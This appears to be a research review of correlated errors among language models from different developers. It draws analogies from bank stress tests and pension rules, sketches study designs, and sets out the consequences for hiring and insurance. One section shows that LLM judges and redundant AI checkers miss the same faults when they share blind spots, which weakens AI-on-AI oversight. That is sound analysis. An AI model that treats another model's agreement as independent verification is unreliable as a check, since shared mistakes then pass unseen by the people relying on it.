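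The correlation between two models' forecasting errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average was 0.77. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27% of questions on which all three were right and extremely confident. The average was then 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single forecaster with some noise, and notes that the usual correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

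That conclusion is too strong, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people make independent random guesses of each event's probability, averaging 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86, because both tend to guess too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. A correlation of 0.77 could therefore come largely from outcomes that nobody foresaw. The figure for people also comes from earlier research, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

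Other results in the study are more convincing. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Metaculus users did much better on the same questions, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so the models' errors were not all bad luck. Measuring each model's distance from the users' forecast instead of from the outcome would remove much of the luck and show more fairly how alike the models are.

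*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Two models that always guess a middling number will both be far too low when the true number is huge, which can make their errors correlate. After the researchers removed the general trend for errors to change with the size of the true answer, the correlation between models' errors was still 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions changed the models' average error by only about 5%. This is fairly good evidence that small models share errors in estimation, though the best models may differ.

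### Have researchers repeated this on newer models?

Kim et al. and Goel et al. studied models released by early 2025, which today's best models have far surpassed. Several 2026 studies cover newer models, but none fully repeats the earlier work.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), the largest of these studies, covers 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It measures how often all the models get the same problem wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

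It is hard to know how many of those 17 problems are real failures until someone checks them by hand, which would take an afternoon. A program marked the answers by comparing them with a key, so a mistake in the key would make every model fail that problem, even the good ones. The program could also have rejected correct answers because of their format. Chen had already replaced an earlier marking program that scored wordy models wrongly.

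Chen also compared 15 of the models on other tests. On a mixture of standard benchmarks, the correlation between two models' failures was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. As on Helm, the correlation was only slightly lower between models from different companies.

Two smaller studies looked at whether newer models also choose the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 missed the same 12 of 46 hard science questions. They chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12, or 50%, compared with an expected 27% after allowing for each model's tendency to favour certain positions in the list of options. A difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The results for two smaller Claude models were clearer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that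 Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 agreed on false statements more often than chance predicts on all three of its question sets. Neither calculation allows for some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

Models from different families may make the same mistakes almost as often as models from the same family, even if their errors are less correlated. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to tell which claims each one treated as true. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for the same family), and with another method of reading the models it was slightly higher. How often two models make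 the same mistake depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, so a modest fall in the correlation doesn't change it much.

The newer results agree with the older ones. But no published study seems to have compared the wrong answers of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4, the models that led the rankings in autumn 2026.

### How much of the agreement comes from difficulty

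Two models will both tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Suppose also that the two models' results are independent within each half.

| Questions | Both right | Both wrong | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|
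| Easy half | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.5% |
| Hard half | 20.25% | 30.25% | 50.5% |
| Whole test | 55.25% | 15.25% | 70.5% |
| Prediction from overall accuracy alone | 49% | 9% | 58% |

Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right and are independent except that both do worse on hard questions. Their overall accuracy alone would predict that their results match on 58% of questions, but they match on 70.5%. Their error consistency is therefore (0.705 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.3.

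Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters in practice. Nikhil Garg had also worked on Kim and colleagues' study, and the new paper reanalyses data from the same two leaderboards. It uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate how able a student is from how hard a question is. In the paper's version, the chance that a model answers correctly is

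Φ(a × ability + d)

where *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. The researchers estimated these numbers from the models' answers, subtracted the predicted chance from each actual result, and measured how closely the remainders matched for each pair of models.

Models' errors were strongly correlated in an analysis that treated all questions as equally easy, much as in earlier studies. When the analysis let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank a great deal, and some pairs of models went from a strongly positive correlation to a slightly negative one. If this analysis is right, much of the excess agreement in the earlier studies came from a null model that ignored differences in difficulty.

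The method also accounts for tempting wrong answers, because it treats each option as a separate item that a model can correctly accept or reject. This answers the objection about exam writers who include typical mistakes, but it can also hide the shared mistakes that a study of monoculture is meant to find. If nearly all models repeat the same myth because they were trained on the same websites, the method will classify the myth as an option that is hard to reject, and the models' agreement on it will count as normal.

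Jo and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, it could describe each question by a list of the models that will get it right. That would leave no agreement to explain, and no two models would appear to be related. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which kinds of agreement don't count as evidence that models are related, because this can't be determined from the data.

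### How a uniform group hides its own similarity

The paper's second finding is that similar models can look independent when researchers compare them only with one another. If five copies of one model take a test, all five will get each question right or all five will get it wrong. A method that estimates difficulty from their answers will rate the questions they got right as very easy and the ones they got wrong as very hard. Difficulty then explains all of their agreement, and the copies seem to have nothing else in common.

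When Jo and colleagues analysed only the OpenAI models on Helm, they found almost no excess correlation, although these models probably share designs and training data. As they added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's became visible. The added models correctly answered some questions that had looked impossible based on OpenAI's models alone, which showed that those questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models.

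The researchers repeated the experiment with simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The mistakes of forty programs of one type looked unrelated until the researchers added programs of other types. The last 25 they added were artificial programs that succeeded at random, regardless of the question. Adding them shows that the choice of models can also exaggerate monoculture. If enough models do equally well on every question, the questions will all appear equally hard, and even ordinary differences in difficulty will look like monoculture.

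The two findings support opposite conclusions about the Helm answers. The models may be nearly independent after accounting for how difficult the questions are. Or they may be so alike that the method has mistaken their shared weaknesses for difficulty, as it did with OpenAI's models alone. Adding more diverse models could help settle this, but if every company builds similar models, there may be none to add. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right.

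The result was clearer in the Hugging Face data, where the models fell into two groups when the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one. The groups seemed to match who had made the models and what they were made from, rather than strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture on that leaderboard. But many of its models are adaptations of the same few open ones, so their similarity isn't evidence that OpenAI's and Google's models share mistakes.

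### Measuring difficulty with people

One solution is to measure difficulty without using the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered these questions, and a question counted as hard if they disagreed a lot about it. Nine models from seven families then answered 1,000 of the questions. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

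The nine models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, using the standard formula 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Each of the three most similar pairs came from two different companies, and the closest pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

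The difficulty of the questions explained little of the models' tendency to make the same mistakes. Kohli calculated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the models' errors had been independent at each level of difficulty, and compared it with the real vote. Difficulty accounted for only 7% of the real vote's shortfall in accuracy when the questions were sorted into three levels, and 13.5% with ten levels. On two similar sets of questions, it accounted for no more than about a third. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

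This is the best evidence that models share mistakes for reasons other than difficulty, because the models' answers weren't used to decide which questions were hard. But a question can be easy for people and hard for every language model. The correct answer was also just the one most people chose. On the questions that all nine models got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", which was the right answer to only about a sixth of all questions. The models may apply that label more broadly than most people do, perhaps because they were trained on similar examples. If so, the models are similar, but the similarity is more a shared convention about the label than a shared failure of reasoning.

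Someone who uses a second model to check the first has the same problem whether both fail because a question is hard or because they learned the same myth. The null model matters to someone asking why the models fail together and whether developers could have avoided it.

### No study has changed the test

None of these studies varied how models are evaluated. They compare finished models, mostly at a single point in time, so they can't separate the effect of shared tests from that of shared data, copying or common methods. For example, the link between accuracy and similarity would appear if developers trained for the same benchmarks, but also if they independently found the best available data or if the answer key contained mistakes.

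The choice of questions also makes it harder to tell whether shared evaluations cause the shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both used well-known benchmarks that developers could aim for, and neither included a comparable set of questions on skills that developers ignored. Models also seem to be alike in their forecasts and their metaphors about time, which were not major targets, and this is some evidence for other causes. But the evidence from forecasts is weak, and Arena's voters reward creative writing, so shared evaluations may have influenced the metaphors too.

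A better study would compare models released before and after a popular leaderboard added a skill, and check whether agreement on errors rose more for that skill than for a similar skill the leaderboard left out. Giving all the models the same questions would also reduce the problem with the null model, because any tempting wrong options would be present in both periods. Researchers would still need to compare models of similar accuracy, since newer models are more accurate and accurate models agree more on their mistakes. Many older open models can still be downloaded, so researchers could do much of this without developers' help.

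## How far the evidence from finance applies to AI developers

Pension funds respond to the tests that regulators set, and in Colombia a looser test made them less inclined to copy one another. AI developers differ from pension funds in their rewards and in how they can raise a score. Most of these differences suggest that a leaderboard does less to make developers alike than a pension test does to make funds alike, though each has exceptions. Bank stress tests are a closer comparison in some ways, but the evidence on them is mixed.

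### Where the comparison is weak

A leaderboard rewards the developers at the top, whereas a pension test penalizes the funds at the bottom. Suppose a developer can follow the standard recipe, which scores 50 on average with a standard deviation of 2, or try an unusual design, which scores 48 on average with a standard deviation of 8. If scores are normally distributed, the developer's chances with each option are as follows.

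| Goal | Standard recipe | Unusual design |
|---|---|---|
| Score at least 45, to pass | 99% | 65% |
| Score above 55, to lead | 1% | 19% |

A developer that only has to pass an evaluation has reason to follow the usual recipe, while one that gains only by leading has reason to try an unusual design, even though it is worse on average. Leaderboards should therefore encourage more variety than pass marks do. The difference is smaller if customers and investors abandon developers that fall far behind, because the leaderboard then works partly like a pass mark.

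Luck also matters less to developers. A fund can't know its ten-year return in advance, so it stays close to the benchmark to limit the risk of falling far behind it. A developer can run most public tests on an unfinished model and keep training until the score is good enough. But it has to choose the basic design months before it sees those scores, and it may still choose a safe one.

A fund can match a share index within days by buying the shares in it, and two funds that do so hold the same portfolio. AI developers have no such direct way to reach a given test score, and two models with the same score can be very different. This is probably the strongest reason to expect less convergence in AI than in finance. It is weaker when developers take shortcuts, such as training on tasks like those in the test or on a leading model's outputs.

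Fund managers can often find out what their rivals hold, whereas AI developers see only their rivals' outputs and published papers. Developers can therefore imitate a model's behaviour more easily than the methods used to build it. But secrecy may not prevent convergence, since American banks seem to have become more alike without access to one another's detailed loan records.

An Australian pension fund faces one legal test that looks back ten years. A developer faces dozens of tests, some of which will disappear before its next model is ready, so it has less reason to plan around any one of them. However, new tests often measure the same skills as the old ones. Artificial Analysis's index includes FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a developer that improved its model's coding for the earlier versions still benefits from that work.

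An Australian fund that fails its performance test twice can't accept new members, but few AI tests can stop a release, so developers will probably respond less to them. Still, a test can change behaviour without a formal penalty. *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests*, by Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco, examines a 2022 European Central Bank exercise that didn't affect capital requirements and whose results for individual banks weren't published. Banks that took part nevertheless cut lending to industries with high greenhouse-gas emissions, compared with banks that didn't. They may have expected the supervisor to act on the results later.

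### Which AI evaluations resemble a pension test

The table lists AI evaluations from most to least like Australia's pension test.

| Evaluation | What the developer has to do | Cost of doing badly |
|---|---|---|
| China's standard for generative AI services | Give at least 90% acceptable answers in a sample | Possible trouble getting permission to offer the service |
| Companies' own safety thresholds | Keep dangerous capabilities below a level, or add safeguards | Extra work, and sometimes a delay |
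| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | Score higher than rivals | Less publicity, fewer customers |
| Arena | Win more votes than rivals | Less publicity, fewer customers |

The pension evidence applies best to binding safety thresholds. A Chinese provider gains little from exceeding the 90% threshold and could lose a lot by missing it, so it has a reason to avoid any answer that an assessor might reject. If several providers refuse the same doubtful requests, their models will become more alike on those requests. This is an inference from finance. Even if researchers found this pattern, it could come from the law, which all the providers have to obey with or without the test.

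The evidence from finance applies less well to companies' own thresholds because these differ from one company to the next. If a regulator set a single threshold for all developers, those close to it would want a safety margin, as cautious funds do. They might create that margin by removing the same kinds of material from their training data.

Open-ended rankings are the least like a pension test. Research on American mutual funds competing for new customers is a better guide to them. It found that leading funds protected large leads, but it found little support for the idea that trailing funds gamble.

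### Did stress tests make American banks more alike?

After the financial crisis of 2008, US law required the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to test whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. Each year the Fed invents a path for unemployment, house prices and other variables, and uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose. A bank passes if it would still have enough capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A bank that fails can lose the right to pay dividends.

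Bank stress tests, like binding AI thresholds, are public, pass-fail and about safety. They also resemble AI benchmarks, because a bank cannot match the test by buying an index, as a fund manager can. For years the Fed kept its stress-test models secret, so banks had to infer from their own results which loans the Fed penalised, much as a developer does with a benchmark whose questions are private.

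Bräuning and Fillat, in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending*, explain how a regulatory stress test could make banks alike. In their theory, banks have similar beliefs about which assets do badly in the test, and each moves money out of those assets. If the banks were different enough to begin with, their portfolios become more alike. This can happen without herding, where banks watch or copy one another.

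The two economists, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, followed 19 tested banks from late 2011 to the end of 2016. For each pair of banks, they compared the share of assets in each broad category, such as cash, securities and retail loans. They averaged the differences and converted the result into a score that rises as portfolios become more alike. They also compared the makeup of the banks' loans to companies in a similar way.

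| What they compared | Rise in average similarity |
|---|---|
| All assets, by broad category | About 6% |
| Loans to companies, by credit rating | About 10% |
| Loans to companies, by region | About 10% |
| Loans to companies, by industry | About 5% |

The score has no natural unit, so a rise of 6% doesn't mean that 6% more of the banks' assets matched. The comparison with untested banks is more informative. Tested and untested large banks were about equally alike before 2012, and the untested ones changed little afterwards.

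Banks that did badly also became more like those that did well. After a bank's result put it in the bottom 25%, its similarity to the top 10% of banks rose by 15.4% more than other banks' did, with a standard error of 4.2 points. The figure was 9.9% for similarity to the top 25% and 6.5% for similarity to the top half.

For loans to companies, the poor performers moved toward the best tenth in credit ratings (8.6%) and industries (6.7%), but not in regions (−0.5%, indistinguishable from zero). According to its published description, the Fed estimated defaults on these loans from the borrower's industry and rating, so banks seem to have adjusted the features that the test counted. This is one of the closest parallels in finance to comparing tested and untested skills in AI models. But average similarity by region rose as much as similarity by rating over the whole period, so something other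 than the test was probably also making banks more alike.

Companies' demand for loans could have changed as well. To check this, Bräuning and Fillat compared several banks lending to the same company in the same quarter. Banks with poor results cut their lending more than the others did, especially for the kinds of loan that produced large losses in the test. The journal version, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025), adds that the shift holds among assets that count equally toward ordinary capital requirements, which makes those requirements a less likely explanation.

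Some of the movement toward the best performers might have happened without the tests. Banks with poor results tended to start with unusual portfolios, and such portfolios are likely to become more ordinary anyway. The calculations adjust for a bank's size and how much it lent to companies, but not for how unusual its portfolio was. The tested banks were also the largest, and other rules introduced after the crisis applied mainly to large banks.

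### Share prices and an untested risk

Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021), in *United They Fall*, studied banks' share prices instead. After removing market-wide movements, they found that the average correlation between two banks' returns rose from 0.10 to 0.15 in 2009 to 2013 to about 0.40 by the end of 2019. The correlation rose by 0.08 to 0.10 more among tested banks than among untested ones. This difference is much smaller than the total rise, so other causes probably account for a good part of the total.

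Banks became more like the other tested banks after failing a test. Gandhi and Purnanandam argue that this makes rival explanations less likely, because changes in monetary policy or the growth of index-tracking funds would not have affected these banks in particular just after they failed the test. But the objection about unusual portfolios applies here too.

Their theory predicts convergence only if the risk that the test measures makes up enough of the total risk and the test constrains banks enough. Otherwise, banks that are good at different kinds of lending may stay different.

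The tested banks also became more exposed to a source of risk that Gandhi and Purnanandam constructed to be unrelated to the factors in the test. In their theory, this happens because the test makes the risks it ignores relatively cheap. If AI tests work the same way, developers' models could come to share weaknesses in skills that no test covers.

### Why European banks became less alike

European stress tests, by contrast, seem to have made banks' portfolios less similar. In *Gaming the Test?*, Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025) matched the 79 banks that the European Union tested in 2021 and the 95 it tested in 2023 with untested banks that had similar businesses and risks. The tested banks' portfolios became about 1% less similar to other banks' in the run-up to a test and about 2% less similar during and after it. The fall was largest among the banks with the worst results, whereas in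 the American study the banks with the worst results had become more similar to the others.

Many of the changes came before the test. Banks that later finished in the bottom quarter had already raised their capital ratios by about 2 percentage points, while those in the top quarter had made no significant change. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that each bank reduced risk in its own way.

The matching is imperfect because the tested banks were still roughly 18 times as large as their matches. Loan results were also mixed in 2023, with some temporary increases in similarity. Even so, the study was a direct check for convergence among banks that took the same test, and it found none.

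Both results may be right. The American study begins around the time the Fed introduced its annual tests and covers five years, whereas European banks had already been through several rounds by 2021. Any convergence from the introduction of testing in Europe could have happened earlier, and the 2% fall would then be the effect of one more round. The American tests also influence capital requirements more directly. The bank evidence suggests that a new test with serious penalties can make banks more alike over several years, but that not every shared test does.

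A recent change to US bank stress tests may provide more evidence. In October 2025 the Fed published its stress test models and proposed to invite comments on them every year. Barr (2025), a Fed governor, dissented in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He warned that banks would rely on the Fed's models instead of their own, creating a "model monoculture," and would crowd into assets that do well in the Fed's models. The Fed approved the changes six to one in September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). If Barr is right, tested banks should become more alike over the next few years than untested ones. That would be a reason to worry that publishing the questions in AI benchmarks could make developers' models more alike too.

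### Before and after a test

The simplest study of AI would compare how much models' errors agree on a tested skill and on a similar untested one, before and after the test appears. Here are invented figures for the average agreement between rival developers' models of similar accuracy.

| If this view is right | Tested skill, before and after | Untested skill, before and after | Difference in the changes |
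|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests make developers alike | 40%, then 50% | 40%, then 43% | +7 points |
| Rivals stay different | 30%, then 31% | 30%, then 31% | 0 |
| Models are alike for other reasons | 40%, then 48% | 40%, then 48% | 0 |

The last column separates the view that shared tests make models similar from the other two views. Researchers would have to look at the levels and trends of agreement to tell the other two apart. High or rising agreement on both skills, beyond what difficulty explains, would favour the view that similarity has other causes. Low and steady agreement, along with lasting differences in capability profiles, would favour the view that rivals stay different.

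Researchers would need a large, fixed set of questions for each skill. To measure error agreement between two models to within about 5 percentage points, they would need about 400 questions that both models get wrong. If both are wrong on a fifth of the questions, each skill would need about 2,000 questions. Someone would also have to save a closed model's answers while it is in use, because no one can question it after its developer withdraws it.

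The European banks show why the starting date matters. If developers learn about a test months before its launch, models released just before the launch may already be influenced by it. Researchers should therefore use the first announcement as the starting date, or an earlier date if the test's designers consulted developers.

Retiring a test gives a second chance to look for an effect, since error agreement should fall back if the test had raised it. A lack of change would be weaker evidence, because developers may keep using training data they already have, and a replacement test may reward the same skill.

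### Tests that arrive at different times

Relying on a single date is risky, as the Colombian reform showed, because something else may happen around the same time, so several dates are better. If a leaderboard added four languages in January, four more in July and another four the following January, researchers could compare each group with the languages not yet covered.

If shared tests lead developers to build similar models, the models' errors should agree more in each group after the tests are introduced there. If common data is the cause, agreement should instead rise after the data is introduced. If rival developers stay different, each should keep its relative strengths across languages.

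This requires that the order in which languages are covered be unrelated to developers' plans. The order could depend on when translators are available, but not on commercial demand. Skills also spill over between languages, so a test in Spanish may change how models answer in Portuguese, which would make the measured effect too small.

Researchers could also compare developers instead of skills, much as the bank studies compared banks. For example, they could compare the large developers subject to the main duties of California's SB 53 with smaller developers that are not. But the smaller developers can still compete on every leaderboard, so this comparison would show the effect of the law, not of public tests in general.

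### Tested and untested skills

In a third kind of study, researchers would write private questions on skills that no prominent test covers, and compare models' answers with their answers to equally difficult questions on tested skills. Researchers could start with today's models, but a single comparison would be weak evidence because tested skills may differ from untested ones in other ways. Repeating the comparison over several generations of models would give stronger evidence.

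The result on untested bank risk complicates this design. If a shared test leads every developer to neglect the same skills, models may become more alike on untested skills too, and the comparison with tested skills will understate the test's effect. Researchers should therefore also measure progress on both kinds of skill. If models improve slowly on untested skills and increasingly make the same errors on them, that would suggest shared neglect, especially if the pattern began after the tests became popular. Common data would better explain equal progress and equal rises in agreement on both kinds of skill. Low agreement on both would again suggest that rivals stay different.

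An evaluator could avoid many of these problems by choosing at random which skills to publish leaderboards for. It would prepare tests of 20 skills, publish 10 of them as leaderboards, keep the other 10 secret, and measure all 20 skills again after two years. Developers' plans could not have influenced the choice, although the published skills would still overlap with the secret ones.

Even this experiment could miss a modest effect. If the change in error agreement varies from skill to skill with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 6 points. Testing more models would not help much, because the main limit on precision is the number of skills. The evaluator would also have to persuade developers to compete on 10 new leaderboards,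 since the experiment is meant to measure the effect of that competition.

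## What could fail together, and how much it would matter

Suppose a company uses five models from different developers to look for dangerous faults in its software, and each model misses 5% of faults. If the misses are independent, all five models miss about 3 in every 10 million faults. Now suppose 2% of faults lie in a blind spot the models share, where each model misses 90% of them. Each model still misses 5% overall if it misses about 3.3% of the other faults. But all five now miss about 1.2% of faults, nearly 40,000 times as many.

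| Number of models | All miss the fault, if independent | All miss the fault, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.2% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 0.7% |

With the blind spot, a second model still helps a lot, but further models add little. The correlation between any two models' misses in this example is only 0.31, while Chen found 0.38 to 0.46 between models from different companies. But the correlation alone doesn't determine how often all five fail. If the faults varied smoothly in difficulty, all five could fail about 0.3% of the time instead of 1.2%, even with the same correlation.

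### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Each model misses 5% of faults with or without the blind spot, so a leaderboard would show the same five scores either way. The difference is visible only in the results on individual faults. In a test of 1,000 faults, about 20 would lie in the blind spot, and all five models would miss about 12 of them.

If the test left out the blind spot, each model would score 96.7% and their misses would look independent. The company would then estimate the chance of a joint miss at about 4 in 100 million.

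*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* gives a similar example about hiring. Three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates, so each has an error rate of 20%. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offers, but if no two companies reject the same candidate, everyone gets at least two offers.

Failing together doesn't increase the average number of mistakes models make, so it makes little difference when people use different models for unrelated work and can tolerate an occasional error. It matters when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes, when an applicant needs only one of several models to accept them, or when many losses at once do more damage than the same losses spread over time.

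Insurers face the last problem. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a loss, an insurer can expect about 10 claims and will almost never see more than 20. If the customers all fail together, the average is still 10, but there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, lists dependence on a handful of model providers among the causes of such accumulated losses. It notes that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps when a provider's service goes down, because the developer can see the failure and switch. It helps much less when the models share a blind spot, because nothing prompts the developer to switch and the backup may make the same mistake.

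### Faults that nobody's data or tests cover

A group of people can matter even if it is too small to affect a model's score. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that every model gets the same case wrong. In one of its constructed examples, the shared training data happen to include no one from a small, qualified group, so every model may reject the group's members.

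If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. If five developers train on the same sample, there is a 37% chance that all five lack data on the group. That chance falls to 0.7% if each developer has its own random sample of 1,000. A model that wrongly rejected everyone in the group would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

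Large language models learn from far more than 1,000 examples, so few groups will be missing entirely. The argument may apply better to the smaller datasets that developers use in later training.

Commercial systems from several companies fail on the same cases. The "Ecosystem-level Analysis" study used results from 2020 to 2022 for systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, the systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%, not necessarily in that order. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Some of the excess will come from recordings that are hard for any system.

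Improvements rarely fixed these shared failures. When Amazon improved its system for judging sentiment, it corrected 303 errors in one dataset, none on texts that both rival systems also got wrong. Across all the improvements studied, cases that every rival failed made up 27% of the errors a company could have fixed, but only 10% of those it fixed. The shared failures that remained may have been unusually hard or wrongly labelled. Still, a rising average score is weak evidence that shared failures are becoming rarer.

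### When one model checks another

Many evaluations use one AI model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the two models make the same mistakes. They used the most accurate model from each company or family as a judge, and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. Judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

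The invented figures below show why. The judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True number correct | 60 | 90 |
| Correct, and the judge is too | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong, with the same answer as the judge | 9 | 4 |
| Number correct according to the judge | 64 | 81 |

The weaker model gains 9 points for mistakes it shares with the judge and loses 5 for questions that only it got right. The stronger model gains 4 and loses 13. The judge therefore reduces a true gap of 30 points to 17, and a reader could mistake the smaller gap for convergence in performance. A judge with access to the correct answers would distort the gap less.

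Programmers have long tried to guard against errors by having several teams write the same program and comparing the results. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a small number of fault types caused most of the joint failures. Les Hatton showed that several versions could still be more reliable than one, even without independent failures.

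AI models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models varied more than programs from the same model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

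Choosing models that differ from one another somewhat reduces a group's errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how alike 38 models were by how well a program could compress their responses together. They used this measure to pick varied groups of five, which voted on benchmark questions. These groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random.

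### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using real résumés, real job descriptions and 20 models from five companies. Each simulated firm ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently and at random, the chance that all of them would reject an applicant would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure was somewhat higher when firms used only each company's latest model. If every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews.

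These figures don't by themselves show that the models treated anyone unfairly. If all the firms wanted the same qualities and judged them perfectly, they would interview the same 25% of applicants and reject the other 75%. Better evidence of shared mistakes is that the models' ratings tended to differ from the researchers' ratings in the same direction. For two typical models from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. But judging a résumé is subjective, so some of the differences may not be mistakes.

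The best data on real applicants come from pymetrics, a supplier of hiring software. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics trained models to recommend people whose play resembled that of an employer's existing staff.

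Among people who applied for four positions, the models recommended rejecting 10% from all four. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would produce roughly 3%. Among those who applied for ten positions, the figure was 4%, also higher than chance would predict. But only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so 4% is about 21 people.

Part of the explanation may be that pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for up to 330 days and reused them for other jobs. An applicant who played badly once could therefore have a worse chance at several employers, even if those employers used different models. By contrast, when researchers in an earlier experiment sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

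Bommasani and colleagues also had the models assess about 900 applicants for nearly 500 kinds of position. The models judged every applicant suitable for at least 11% of the positions. In a more realistic simulation, though, applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The researchers could not observe how good the applicants were or whom the employers hired. Since all the models came from one supplier, the study can't show whether rival developers' models reject the same people.

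### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Sharing an algorithm can harm employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. A firm's own evaluator recognises the outstanding candidate 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. If the evaluator or the algorithm fails to recognise the outstanding candidate, it ranks that candidate last. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

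| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. One of them then hires the outstanding candidate 80% of the time. If both used their own evaluators, the figure would be 84%, because the second firm could notice someone the first had overlooked. The figure is highest, at 92%, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own evaluator, but the firm with the evaluator would then do better by switching to the algorithm.

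The loss is small here, as it was in the examples that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated. In one, the firms' total benefit was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms, sharing lowered each firm's benefit from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, and for some patterns of random error, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps.

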